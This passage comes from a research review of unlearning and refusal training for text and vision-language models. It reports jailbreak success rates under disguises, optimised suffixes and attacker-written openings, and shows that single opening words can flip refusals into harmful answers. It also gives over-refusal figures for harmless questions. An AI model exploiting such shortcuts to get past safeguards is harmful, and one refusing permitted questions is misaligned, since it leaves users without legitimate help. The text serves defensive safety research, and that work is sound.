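- a retain loss, which is the ordinary loss on answers to 500 harmless questions.

The test requests came from two other collections, one with 100 requests and one with 217. The models received each request in plain form and inside 20 disguises, such as role-play. None of the disguises appeared in the training data.

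The table gives results for the collection of 100. "Any version" is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the 21 versions. Perplexity measures how improbable harmful answers to these new requests are under the model. The last column uses XSTest, the benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Refusal training is the same method without the penalty.

| Model | Training | Plain | Disguised | Any version | Perplexity | Harmless questions refused |
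|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 7.0% | 82.6% | 100% | 3.4 | 8.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Refusal training | 1.0% | 68.6% | 100% | 3.8 | 30.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | DPO | 0% | 11.9% | 87% | 1,300 | 37.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | Gradient ascent with a limit | 0% | 6.1% | 55% | 860 million | 32.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Safe Unlearning | 0% | 4.4% | 45% | 110,000 | 24.0% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 10.0% | 79.8% | 100% | 3.7 | 3.6% |
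| Mistral-7B | Refusal training | 0% | 38.5% | 100% | 3.2 | 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 0% | 14.5% | 88% | 1,100 | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Gradient ascent with a limit | 0% | 11.3% | 77% | 120,000 | 18.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Safe Unlearning | 0% | 6.9% | 70% | 48 million | 19.6% |

Refusal training was enough for plain requests, but the penalty mattered when requests were both new and disguised. Adding it cut the harmful-answer rate from 68.6% to 4.4% on Vicuna and from 38.5% to 6.9% on Mistral. Results on the larger collection were similar. With only 20 training requests, the rate on Vicuna was 7.7%. For comparison, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose developers used about 100,000 safety examples, gave harmful answers to 38.0% of the disguised requests.

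A persistent attacker would do better than these averages suggest. Someone who tried all 21 versions would have gotten Vicuna to give a harmful answer to 45% of the requests, and Mistral to 70%. Zhang and colleagues report that many of these answers only expressed agreement and gave no harmful details, so the true figures may be considerably lower. The program that judged the answers was about 93% accurate on a similar test, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

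### Perplexity on unseen harmful answers

The training data contained none of the new harmful answers. Before training, Vicuna's perplexity on these answers was 3.4, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 29%. After Safe Unlearning, perplexity was above 100,000 for both models and both collections, so a typical token had a probability below one in 100,000.

The same uncensored model wrote both the harmful answers in the training data and those used to measure perplexity, so some of the increase in perplexity may come from that model's writing style rather than the harmful content. The harmful-answer rates avoid this problem because they are based on the trained model's own answers.

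Perplexity also predicts the rate of harmful answers poorly once perplexity is very high. On Vicuna, gradient ascent with a limit produced a much higher perplexity than Safe Unlearning, but also a slightly higher rate of harmful answers. Yao and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with OPT-1.3B.

### What the experiment held out

In both versions of the study, the test requests were new but involved kinds of harm that also appeared in training. In the original version, one training request asked for a plan to steal from a charity, and one test request asked how to rob someone at a cash machine. The revised version took 200 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and split them at random into equal training and test sets. Neither version trained a model on only one kind of harm, such as theft, and then tested it on another, such as bombs.

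The revised version shows that the effect also occurs in a newer, larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Refusal training reduced its harmful-answer rate for disguised requests from 42.7% to 22.9%, and Safe Unlearning reduced it to 0.2%. When an attacker wrote the opening of a harmful reply, the rate was 90% before training, 91% after refusal training and 0% after Safe Unlearning. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 78.9.

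### Shared phrases and similar representations

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the ripple effect. The first is that harmful answers share phrases and steps. After Safe Unlearning, Vicuna gave a low probability to an answer about sneaking into a cinema. The training answers included some of its steps, such as using a fake ID, but not others, such as posing as a critic with a fake camera.

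Openings such as "Here are a few methods" also became unlikely, but only after harmful requests. In an answer about throwing a friend's phone in a river and blaming someone else, the probability of a word in such an opening fell from 0.42 to about one in 100 billion. In an answer about unusual Christmas traditions, the probability of "Here" fell only from 0.950 to 0.934, so the model had learned more than just to avoid the phrase.

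The second explanation is that the model may represent harmful answers similarly whatever the request looks like, so lowering the probability of a few should affect many others. The researchers gave the model answers without the questions, took the last-layer vector at the end of each answer, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless answers formed separate groups. Disguising a request, however, moved its vector far from that of the plain version, which may be why refusal training failed on disguised requests.

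The plot is weaker evidence than the harmful-answer rates. Its harmless answers were responses to harmless questions, so the two groups differed in subject as well as harmfulness. A plot also cannot show that the grouping causes the transfer.

The explanation also does not extend easily to false statements about images. Whether "There is a fork on the table" is a bad response depends on the photograph, and nothing in the wording shows whether it is true. Transfer between harmful answers is therefore little reason to expect transfer between answers that describe invented objects.

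### Testing one kind of harm against another

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, ran the experiment suggested by the theft and bomb example, though they removed weights from text models instead of training with a loss. They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, then set the most important ones to zero, except those also needed for ordinary tasks. Removing about one weight in every 100,000 to 200,000 substantially reduced harmful answers.

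To test transfer, weights were chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, and removed, and harmful answers of another kind, such as hate speech, were then measured. Requests that belonged to both kinds were excluded, so a request for malware that steals personal data could not help select the weights if the test was about privacy. For almost every pair of categories, removing the weights for one kind of harm also substantially reduced harmful answers of the other kind. The sets of weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, while a set for harmful answers shared almost no weights with a set for trivia questions.

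This supports the idea of a shared mechanism but does not prove that a penalty on bad answers acts on that mechanism. The mechanism was much easier to separate from other abilities in models with safety training. In successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, Orgad and colleagues could impair harmful answers, beyond making the model refuse, only from the DPO stage onwards. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, they found no such separation once they disabled refusals. Safe Unlearning nevertheless transferred well on a model of the same name. Transfer may therefore not require a small, separate set of weights, and shared phrases may explain part of it.

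### Unusual harms and harmless look-alikes

If shared phrases and steps cause the transfer, it should be weaker for harms whose answers have little in common. Zhang and colleagues note that two sets of instructions for a pipe bomb list nearly the same materials and steps, while two persuasive articles claiming that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was inflated use different arguments. Unlearning one article therefore leaves most of the material for another intact, and they describe such open-ended requests as a harder case.

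If the explanation is right, training should also damage harmless answers that resemble harmful ones. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o read each harmful answer and write a harmless question that needed similar knowledge. The example they gave it paired a guide to spreading malware with a question about how to test and distribute a program. The trained models still answered 97% to 99% of GPT-4o's questions, so the training did not remove everything close to the harmful subject.

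On XSTest, Safe Unlearning increased refusals of harmless questions from 8.0% to 24.0% for Vicuna and from 3.6% to 19.6% for Mistral. But refusal training without the penalty increased them more, so the refusal examples are a more likely cause than the penalty. The results may be worse than on the GPT-4o questions because XSTest questions sound dangerous, while the GPT-4o questions only need related knowledge.

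Orgad and colleagues also found that removing the weights for harmful answers somewhat impaired the models' responses on neighbouring subjects. The models refused more harmless questions about financial advice, for example. Some information is harmful only in certain contexts. Nitroglycerin, for instance, is both an explosive and a heart medicine. Zhang and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

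### Refusals tied to single words

Training a VLM on harmful questions can appear to transfer to new questions when the model has learned only a superficial cue. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-1.5 models trained on VLGuard, a dataset that pairs harmful questions about images with refusals and harmless ones with normal answers. In the training data, only harmful questions began with "share", while other opening words were far more common in harmless questions. The trained models relied on these words to decide whether to refuse.

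Changing the opening word of a harmful question could turn a refusal into a harmful answer, but rewording the question without introducing a word linked to normal answers had little effect. Starting a harmless question with "share" could make the model refuse it. Replacing "share" with a blank lowered the probability of a refusal, which is direct evidence that the word influenced the response.

The words that led to refusals or normal answers depended on the training data. A LLaVA model trained on SPA-VL with reinforcement learning also had such shortcuts, but one common question word that led to normal answers after VLGuard training led to refusals after SPA-VL training. One change of wording raised the SPA-VL model's harmful-answer rate from about 12% to nearly 30%, and another raised its refusal rate on harmless questions from about 39% to 79%.

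These shortcuts are easy to miss when testing with held-out questions from the same dataset, which contain the same pattern, or with some standard attacks. When Chen and colleagues added an optimised string of meaningless characters to harmful questions, the VLGuard models gave harmful answers only about 4% to 6% of the time. They did so much more often when the question started with a word linked to normal answers.

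### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal training with two unlearning methods, all using VLGuard. "Mixed" refusal training adds VLGuard to the model's ordinary training data, while "later" refusal training trains the finished model on it. The unlearning methods were RMU, which pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful examples towards a random vector, and NPO, which they applied to the harmful questions alone, without answers.

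The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after rewording the questions. The SPA-VL questions test transfer to a new dataset. In the second figure, a harmful question counts as a failure if any of its three rewordings got a harmful answer, while each harmless question is reworded only once.

| Training | Harmful answers, VLGuard | Harmless refused, VLGuard | Harmful answers, SPA-VL | Harmless refused, SPA-VL |
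|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% → 90.3% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 46.4% → 52.1% | 14.7% → 9.8% |
| Refusal, mixed | 0.2% → 55.0% | 4.5% → 91.8% | 14.3% → 37.7% | 68.7% → 98.9% |
| Refusal, later | 0.2% → 46.8% | 2.7% → 90.8% | 13.6% → 33.0% | 60.4% → 100.0% |
| NPO | 2.5% → 12.9% | 2.5% → 11.7% | 18.5% → 24.2% | 16.6% → 17.4% |
| RMU | 1.3% → 10.2% | 1.3% → 7.6% | 17.7% → 22.6% | 18.1% → 19.2% |

Refusal training gave the fewest harmful answers on both datasets with the original wording, but the unlearning methods did much better than refusal training after rewording. Some of the increase on harmful questions comes from giving the model three chances to produce a harmful answer. With only one rewording, the rate of harmful answers on VLGuard was 24.7% after mixed refusal training, 7.0% after NPO and 5.1% after RMU. Unlearning lowered accuracy on standard image questions by about one to two points.

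After refusal training, the models also wrongly refused 60% to 69% of the harmless questions in SPA-VL, even before rewording, compared with less than 5% in VLGuard. The harmless examples in VLGuard had taught the models when to answer VLGuard questions, but this did not carry over to SPA-VL.

Unlearning seems to weaken the shortcut without removing it. Chen and colleagues argue that unlearning avoids shortcuts because it does not train the model to connect questions with refusals, but the unlearned models also gave harmful answers and refused harmless questions more often when the questions were reworded. The harmful and harmless training questions still began with different words, and a model could use that difference to decide when to apply what it had learned.

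The unlearned models also avoided harmful answers in different ways. Before rewording, RMU gave irrelevant replies to 94.0% of harmful VLGuard questions and refused 4.8%, while NPO gave irrelevant replies to 46.4% and refused 51.1%. The judge counted vague, badly written and nonsensical replies as irrelevant. On harmless questions, the researchers counted only refusals as failures, so an irrelevant reply would count as a success. The models' accuracy on standard image questions makes widespread nonsense unlikely, but they could still give poor answers to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

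This comparison is only indirect evidence about penalising bad answers, because RMU changes internal vectors and this version of NPO penalises questions. Safe Unlearning tested the penalty more directly by comparing the same method with and without it, but only on text models.

### Number and variety of training questions

More training questions can help, but the number needed depends on the method. In *SPA-VL*, DPO on 100 examples had almost no effect. With 5,000 examples, the harmful-answer rate on AdvBench fell to 10.0%, and with 30,000 it reached zero. Safe Unlearning transferred broadly with 20 to 100 requests, perhaps because it used five varied harmful answers for each and trained directly on refusals. The studies also used different models and tests, so they don't establish a minimum number. In *Safety Mirage*, the harmful-answer rate on reworded questions was 18.8% after NPO on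 a random tenth of the safety data and 12.9% after NPO on the full set. Both rates were well below those after refusal training.

SPA-VL also compares types of training question. Its dataset has three types for each image. The easy questions are closely related to the picture and usually begin with the same few question words. A language model rewrote them as harder questions and as harmful statements that invite the vision-language model to agree. The table compares LLaVA-1.5-7B after DPO on about 10,000 examples of each type, or on a mixture of all three. The AdvBench suffix is an added instruction to begin the reply with agreement.

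| Training questions | HarmEval | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, with suffix | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 2.3% | 3.9% | 24.0% | 3.7% |
| Hard questions | 0.8% | 2.1% | 11.5% | 3.9% |
| Hard statements | 8.7% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Mixture | 0.4% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.5% |

The mixture did best on every test except AdvBench with the suffix, where statements did slightly better. Statements may have helped there because, like the suffix, they press the model to agree. But a model trained only on statements did worst on HarmEval, so the ability to resist one kind of wording did not fully transfer to others.

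The smaller differences in this table are unreliable because the paper reports conflicting rates for what appears to be the same model trained on the mixture. It gives both 5.8% and 0.6% on plain AdvBench, and on HarmEval it gives 0.4% in two places and 6.1% in another. On AdvBench with the suffix, training on a mixture gives a rate of 6.5%, against 24.0% for training on easy questions, and this advantage is large enough to be more convincing.

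Variety in the answers mattered even more. The rate on AdvBench with the suffix was 65.4% when both answers in each pair came from the three safest models, 60.8% when they came from the five least safe models, and 6.5% when they came from all 12 models. SPA-VL suggests that the model needs to see both bad patterns to avoid and good ones to follow.

### Separating topic, wording, image and answer style

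Most of these tests change several things at once. A request from another dataset may have a new topic, new wording and a new kind of picture, so it is unclear which change caused a failure. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, offer a better design for such tests, although they trained on refusals without a penalty. They wrote 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair had the same image and question, but one asked for a written answer and the other for a point or box marking something in the image, which a robot or other software might act on directly.

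Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on different kinds of refusal examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model refused, so higher is better. The new questions come from the dataset used in training, and the new domain is robot safety, which the training data did not cover.

| Refusal examples in training | Written answer, new questions | Written answer, new domain | Box, new questions | Box, new domain |
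|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 45.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Written requests only | 86.5% | 63.4% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Box requests only | 95.6% | 84.8% | 94.2% | 71.3% |
| Both | 92.9% | 79.9% | 96.5% | 68.9% |

Training the model to refuse requests for written answers carried over to a new domain but not to requests to draw boxes, which it refused less often than before. This may be because the training data still contained ordinary box-drawing tasks that the model always completed. Training it to refuse box requests did carry over to written answers, but the comparison is uneven because training used 100 refusal examples for boxes and 20 for written answers. Training on box requests alone also raised refusals on a separate test of harmless questions from 15.3% to 55.0%, compared with 24.7% when the training included both kinds of request.

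Transfer to the new domain also varied by type of harm, which an average over the whole domain does not show. After training on both kinds of request, the model refused 97.2% of box requests that would harm a person, but only 59.0% of those that would harm the robot and 64.0% of those that would damage property.

A convincing test of a penalty would change one feature at a time in the same way. Suppose a training request shows a shelf of cleaning products and asks which two to mix to make a poisonous gas. Four comparisons would separate the possible causes of transfer:

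- **Topic:** ask about a different kind of harm in a similar sentence, after removing every example of that harm from the training data.
- **Wording:** keep the photograph and the aim but change the opening words, and give harmless questions the openings that were common in harmful ones.
- **Image:** keep the question's words, such as "Which two of these should I mix?", but show a shelf of fruit juices, for which a normal answer is correct.
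- **Answer style:** keep the request but ask for numbered steps, a story or a box around the two bottles.

Each comparison should include a model trained on the same refusals and harmless examples but without the penalty, as in Safe Unlearning. The judge should count harmful answers, refusals and nonsense separately, on both harmful and harmless questions.

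## Transfer between text and images

A user can ask a VLM for something harmful through text, images or both. Collecting harmful images with matching questions is slow and expensive, while large collections of harmful text already exist. If training on text alone also protected a model against harmful images, developers would not need to collect them.

One reason to expect transfer is that, in most VLMs, images affect the answer only through the backbone. A penalty that makes the backbone less likely to write bomb-making instructions might therefore work whether the request comes as text or as an image.

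However, the argument is incomplete, because training lowers the probability of an answer after particular requests, and the vectors from a photograph of a bomb differ from those for the word "bomb". Only experiments can show whether the backbone treats the two alike.

### Training on text alone

In *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They used Yao, Xu and Liu's three-loss recipe for text models, with a refusal as the replacement response. They gave gradient ascent a weight of 0.5 and the refusal and KL retain losses a weight of 1 each.

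Training changed only small LoRA adapters in the backbone, while the vision encoder and projection stayed frozen. The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of text questions and answers, and the harmless ones came from TruthfulQA, whose questions are easy to answer with common misconceptions.

For comparison, they trained other copies of each model on images. In one image set, FigStep, the harmful request appears in the picture as the title of an empty list, and the typed text is an instruction to fill in the list. Another set, JailBreakV, combines attacks from eight sources. They trained some copies with the penalty and others only on refusals and normal answers.

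The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers. The first three columns use labels from Llama Guard, a classifier that marks answers as safe or unsafe. In Jailbreak in Pieces, much of the harmful content is in the pictures, and the typed requests ask things such as how to make the objects shown. For the last column, three volunteers judged answers to the same set without knowing which model wrote them.

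| Training | Held-out typed questions | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV | Jailbreak in Pieces, human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% | 92.0% |
| Text, with penalty | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| FigStep images, with penalty | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% | 16.2% |
| FigStep images, no penalty | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% | 32.7% |
| JailBreakV images, no penalty | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 19.2% |

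Training on text alone protected the model against both sets of image attacks. On LLaVA-1.6, it lowered the rate from 54.9% to 2.1% on Jailbreak in Pieces and from 40.7% to 1.6% on JailBreakV. It also worked on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and on InstructBLIP, which connects its encoder to its backbone differently.

Chakraborty and colleagues also noticed that a model trained only on refusals usually carried on once it had started a harmful answer. A model trained with the penalty sometimes started to comply and then switched to a refusal mid-sentence. They suggest that the penalty teaches the model to steer away from harmful text as it writes, while refusal training mostly teaches it to recognise certain requests.

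### Cost and ordinary answers

Training LLaVA-1.5 on text took 2.2 hours, compared with 13.7 to 14.7 hours for the versions that used images. Accuracy on VQA-v2, a test of short questions about images, barely changed (68.2% to 68.5%), and Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that the model had kept its usefulness.

After training, LLaVA-1.5's longer answers scored lower on a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The score on held-out TruthfulQA questions fell from 0.49 to 0.31, even though the retain loss was meant to preserve performance on this kind of question. On a set of longer instructions about images, the score fell from −0.31 to −0.48. VQA-v2 could not detect this damage because its answers are a word or a short phrase. LLaVA-1.6 was damaged much less, with its TruthfulQA score falling from 1.25 to 1.20.

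*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later replicated the same method, gradient ascent on text alone, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with much worse results. The trained model repeated itself, and its score fell from 33.7 to 17.8 on MMStar, a test of image understanding, and from 29.8 to zero on the open-ended MM-Vet. Safe Unlearning, the NPO-style method that transferred well between text requests, avoided most of this damage. It also used only text for training, and the model scored 33.1 on MMStar and 26.7 on MM-Vet. The collapse was therefore more likely caused by gradient ascent than by training on text. This fits the earlier finding that the results of gradient ascent depend heavily on when training stops.

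### Kind of input or variety of data

Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that training on images brought no benefit over text. Their experiment does not isolate the effect of using images, because the text and image sets also differed in size and coverage. The text set, PKU-SafeRLHF, covers many kinds of harm in many wordings. The image set, FigStep, is small, and all its pictures use the same trick. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the poor coverage of the image data may explain why it did worse.

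The JailBreakV results support this explanation. Refusal training on that more varied set, without a penalty, left a rate of 7.9% on Jailbreak in Pieces, almost the same as the 7.5% after text training. The volunteers saw a bigger difference, 19.2% against 7.7%. But each volunteer judged only 252 answers across several models and test sets, so these percentages are based on few cases.

The study provides better evidence about the penalty. Two copies of LLaVA-1.5 were trained on the same FigStep images and refusals, one with the penalty and one without. The rate on Jailbreak in Pieces was 28.5% with the penalty and 61.1% without it, and the human check also found about half as many harmful answers with the penalty. The version without the penalty also replaced the KL retain loss with the ordinary loss on the original model's answers. Both retain losses act only on harmless questions, so this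 difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Questions that give the harm away

Text training may also have looked more effective than it was because the typed question in many image tests is harmful by itself. A model can pass such a test by reading the question and ignoring the image. Hu and colleagues used a safety classifier to judge the image-question pairs in four test sets, with and without the image. In JailBreakV, the classifier judged 65.4% of the pairs unsafe with the image and 65.0% unsafe both with and without it. The gap was below one percentage point in all four sets.

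This weakens the JailBreakV result, which may show only that a model trained on harmful text still recognises harmful text when an image accompanies it. The Jailbreak in Pieces result is harder to explain this way. Some requests in that set are recognisably harmful from the text alone, such as one about taking the objects in the picture onto a plane without being caught, but others ask only how to build what the image shows. The study did not pair those requests with harmless pictures, so it is unclear whether the model recognised the bomb in the image or had become more likely to refuse requests worded that way.

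Hu and colleagues therefore built a test, VLSBench, in which the questions sound harmless and only the images reveal the danger. One of its 2,241 image-question pairs combines a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about getting fast results from "this equipment". The table compares training methods for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSBench and on VLSafe, one of the sets whose questions reveal the harm. An answer counts as safe if the model refuses or warns the user.

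| Training | Safe answers, VLSafe | Safe answers, VLSBench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 6.6% | 33.7 |
| Text, Safe Unlearning | 99.0% | 11.7% | 33.1 |
| Text, supervised | 99.6% | 14.0% | 33.7 |
| Text, DPO | 98.0% | 14.0% | 34.7 |
| Images and text, supervised | 96.0% | 21.3% | 34.5 |
| Images and text, DPO | 99.9% | 27.0% | 30.8 |

Every method looks almost perfect on VLSafe but does badly on VLSBench, where training with images does better than training on text alone. This comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the kind of input from the effect of the amount of data, since DPO with images used 30,000 pairs of answers.

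Text training worked better on a stronger model. Qwen2-VL-7B gave safe answers to 13.8% of the VLSBench pairs before training, 67.4% after supervised training on text and 78.4% after supervised training with images. Most of the improvement therefore needed no images, at least for supervised training, which has no penalty. LLaVA-1.5 may have gained less because it is worse at working out what a picture implies. That is not the whole problem, though, because adding a safety instruction to the prompt raised its share of safe answers to 44.5% on a sample of 500 pairs, more than any training method achieved with this model on the full test.

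### Both directions

If text training can protect a model against images, image training might also protect it against typed requests. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions with the same three losses and weights. It used three VLMs that connect images to the backbone in different ways. LLaVA-1.5 has a simple projection, InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS feeds image information into layers throughout the backbone.

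Text training used 1,500 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the models were then tested on 500 FigStep images. Image training used 1,500 examples from JailBreakV, and the models were then tested on 72 typed requests covering 12 harmful subjects in six styles. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers before and after training, as classified by Llama Guard 4.

| Model | Text training, typed requests | Text training, FigStep images | Image training, image requests | Image training, typed requests |
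|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.7% → 0.0% | 33.8% → 0.4% | 51.1% → 2.4% | 36.1% → 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 22.5% → 1.1% | 12.4% → 0.0% | 26.9% → 1.2% | 15.3% → 2.8% |
| IDEFICS | 32.8% → 0.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% | 28.5% → 7.9% | 31.9% → 9.7% |

Balaji and colleagues conclude that forgetting transfers more easily from text to images than from images to text. The results fit this conclusion, but the two tests were not equally hard. The FigStep images all use one format, while the typed requests include indirect ones, such as a question about the materials used for demolition in mining, and many people might accept some of the answers. The image training was also partly text training, because most harmful JailBreakV questions are harmful even without the picture. The 13.9% that remained on LLaVA may therefore have causes other than a barrier between images and text.

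The paper attributes the differences between the three models to how each one connects images to the backbone, but its figures make this hard to judge. It reports what appears to be the same image training of IDEFICS twice, with a harmful-answer rate on typed requests of 9.7% in one place and 1.4% in the other. Variation of that size between runs could produce most of the differences between the models.

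The paper also compares training different parts of each model. Training only the encoder or only the projection left LLaVA's answers to typed requests exactly as harmful as before, because a typed request never passes through either part.

### Requests written in other visual styles

Text training transferred almost perfectly to FigStep, but less well to more varied images. Balaji and colleagues made 90 new images containing harmful requests written in 11 styles, including recipes, role-play, foreign languages and encoded text. After the models were trained on text, Llama Guard classified 16.3% of LLaVA's answers to these images as harmful, 19.2% of InstructBLIP's and 39.4% of IDEFICS's. On FigStep, the rate was at most 0.4% for each model.

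The paper describes this as recovering most of the suppressed behaviour, because 58% to 69% of the replies contained no standard refusal phrase. That count includes nonsense as well as harmful answers. The paper reports this test only for trained models, so it does not show how much of the original behaviour came back.

To improve transfer, the paper proposes CrossInf, which trains only selected parts of the backbone. CrossInf estimates how strongly each part links the training examples to a small set of examples in the other form, such as typed requests when the training uses images. It then applies the three losses only to the most influential 30% or 50% of the parts. Developers need only a few dozen examples in the other form because CrossInf never trains on them.

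CrossInf lowered LLaVA's harmful-answer rate on typed requests from 13.9% to 1.4% and the other two models' rates to zero. It also lowered all three rates to zero on the 90 new images. LLaVA's accuracy on VQA-v2 was 74.4%, compared with 75.3% after ordinary training. Balaji and colleagues chose the percentage of parts that worked best for each model, so developers should expect somewhat worse results.

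After training, 43.1% of LLaVA's replies to typed requests also contained no refusal phrase, up slightly from 40.3%. In the published examples, the model repeats the question seven times or says a dozen times that it does not understand. These replies are harmless, but they suggest the same breakdown in language that gradient ascent caused elsewhere.

Human labels give another reason to be cautious about rates near zero. Three people labelled 175 answers from before and after training, and their labels confirmed a large drop in the harmful-answer rate, of 36 percentage points. But Llama Guard had missed about half of the answers they considered harmful, including 74% of those written after training. Trained models often complied only partly or indirectly, and the classifier tended to accept such answers.

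### Forgetting facts

A more controlled experiment, on facts instead of harmful answers, found the opposite pattern. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained newer models to forget facts about 250 people, places, films and other subjects. Each training passage had one version that named the subject and another that replaced the name with a photograph and a phrase such as "the person in the picture". The test questions came in the same two versions, with different photographs. Both kinds of training therefore used the same facts and the same number of examples, unlike in the studies of harmful answers.

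The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B still gave the correct answer about the subjects it was meant to forget, so lower is better. In these versions, all the model's parameters were trained. DPO used a passage with false facts as the chosen response and the true passage as the rejected one.

| Method | Text training, typed question | Text training, question with photo | Image training, question with photo | Image training, typed question |
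|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 74.2% | 52.4% | 66.8% |
| NPO | 49.8% | 71.0% | 45.2% | 62.9% |
| DPO | 58.9% | 75.8% | 56.0% | 68.4% |
| Refusal training | 52.9% | 72.6% | 48.8% | 64.3% |

Text training with NPO removed 41% of the model's original accuracy on typed questions but only 14% when a photograph replaced the name. When a question named Taylor Swift, the trained model said it did not know exactly where she was born, but it answered correctly when shown her picture instead.

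Training on images transferred to text better than training on text transferred to images, though still incompletely. Liu and colleagues measured each fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. On average, this fall was 21.2 percentage points smaller on image questions than on text questions after text training, and 12.2 points smaller on text questions than on image questions after image training. Image training transferred better with all four methods, with both full training and LoRA, and on the larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

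Forgetting also affected other knowledge. Image training with NPO, the method that caused the most forgetting, lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 66.1% on photo questions about subjects the model was meant to retain.

Several differences could explain why text training worked so well against harmful images and so badly here. A birthplace belongs to one person, so forgetting it cannot spread through shared phrases and steps, as forgetting harmful answers may. Text training also taught the model to avoid the fact after the person's name, which the photo question does not contain. In most tests of harmful requests, by contrast, the typed question still contains something the model can recognise. The photo questions are closer in this respect to VLSBench, where text training was also weaker.

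### Choosing text or an image for each example

The studies so far gave the model either text or images throughout training. In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether some examples work better with text and others with images. They used a language model to write a one-sentence description of each image in VLGuard, so that each training example could include either the image or its description. They trained with NPO and a retain loss, and all the test questions used images.

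LLaVA-1.5-7B refused or gave an irrelevant reply to 28.7% of harmful requests before training. After training on 341 harmful examples, the rate rose to 47.6% with the text versions and 32.6% with the originals, which included images. Text training also caused slightly more failures on harmless questions, 23.5% compared with 19.0%. The judge counted both refusals and irrelevant replies to these questions as failures.

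Training on images without the original questions gave 35.5%, but this is not a fair comparison. The target responses were neutral descriptions of the pictures, so the penalty did not apply to the harmful answers.

Unlike the training data in the earlier studies, these text versions describe the picture. The backbone learns in words from the same combination of scene and question that it will later process with an image. Text-only training against false statements about an image would also need such descriptions, but none of these studies tried it.

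Yao and colleagues then proposed ModRoute, which decides whether to present each training example with its image or as text. It measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the image's pixels and switches the most sensitive examples to text. This is meant to avoid large updates driven by the image while keeping enough images that the model continues to use them. The method treats harmless examples the same way and repeats the measurement as training proceeds.

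The table compares the method with simpler choices on VLGuard. "Avoided" is the share of harmful requests that got a refusal or an irrelevant reply, and "failed" is the share of harmless questions that got either.

| Form of the training examples | LLaVA-1.5-7B, avoided | LLaVA-1.5-7B, failed | Qwen3-VL-4B, avoided | Qwen3-VL-4B, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with images | 43.2% | 27.2% | 65.1% | 1.1% |
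| All text | 46.3% | 19.4% | 89.9% | 1.4% |
| Half text, chosen at random | 49.0% | 17.9% | 95.7% | 1.8% |
| Half text, chosen by ModRoute | 97.6% | 30.5% | 97.8% | 2.3% |

On LLaVA, ModRoute avoided twice as many harmful requests as a random choice, but it also failed on far more harmless questions than the untrained model, which failed on 10.6%. The paper's main score obscures much of this increase because it gives avoidance a weight of 60% and failures on harmless questions only 20%. A random choice of 75% of the examples gave almost the same result as ModRoute in one run, but over five runs its score varied widely, while ModRoute's was more consistent.

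Results on the newer Qwen3-VL-4B support mixing the two forms more strongly. With either mixture, the model avoided more than 95% of harmful requests and failed on about 2% of harmless questions. Choosing the examples at random worked nearly as well as choosing them by their gradients. For a current model, it may be enough to describe half of the images in words and keep the rest as images.

Yao and colleagues also checked whether text did well only because the questions in VLGuard reveal the harm. A language model classified the question as harmless in more than 70% of the harmful examples, so the danger usually came from the image or from its combination with the question. This answers part of the criticism from *VLSBench*, but it does not show that text would work without the descriptions, which give the model the image's contents in words.

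In a harder test, LLaVA was trained to forget facts about invented people whom it could identify only by their faces. Before this training, it recalled 90% of the facts to be forgotten. Using only text worked slightly better than using only images, lowering recall to 65% rather than 68%. When ModRoute selected a quarter of the examples to switch, recall fell to 30%, compared with 52% when the quarter was selected at random. But recall of the facts to be kept also fell, from 93% to 65%. When ModRoute switched half of the examples, the model recalled more of the facts to be kept (75%), but also more of those to be forgotten (46%).

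## Training on pairs of good and bad answers

To reduce false statements, developers now usually train VLMs with DPO or one of its variants, using pairs of answers to the same question about an image. The chosen answer shows the model what to write instead of the bad one. But DPO can cause likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less probable. The way the two answers in a pair differ strongly affects how often this happens and what the model writes as a result.

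### Words that appear in both answers

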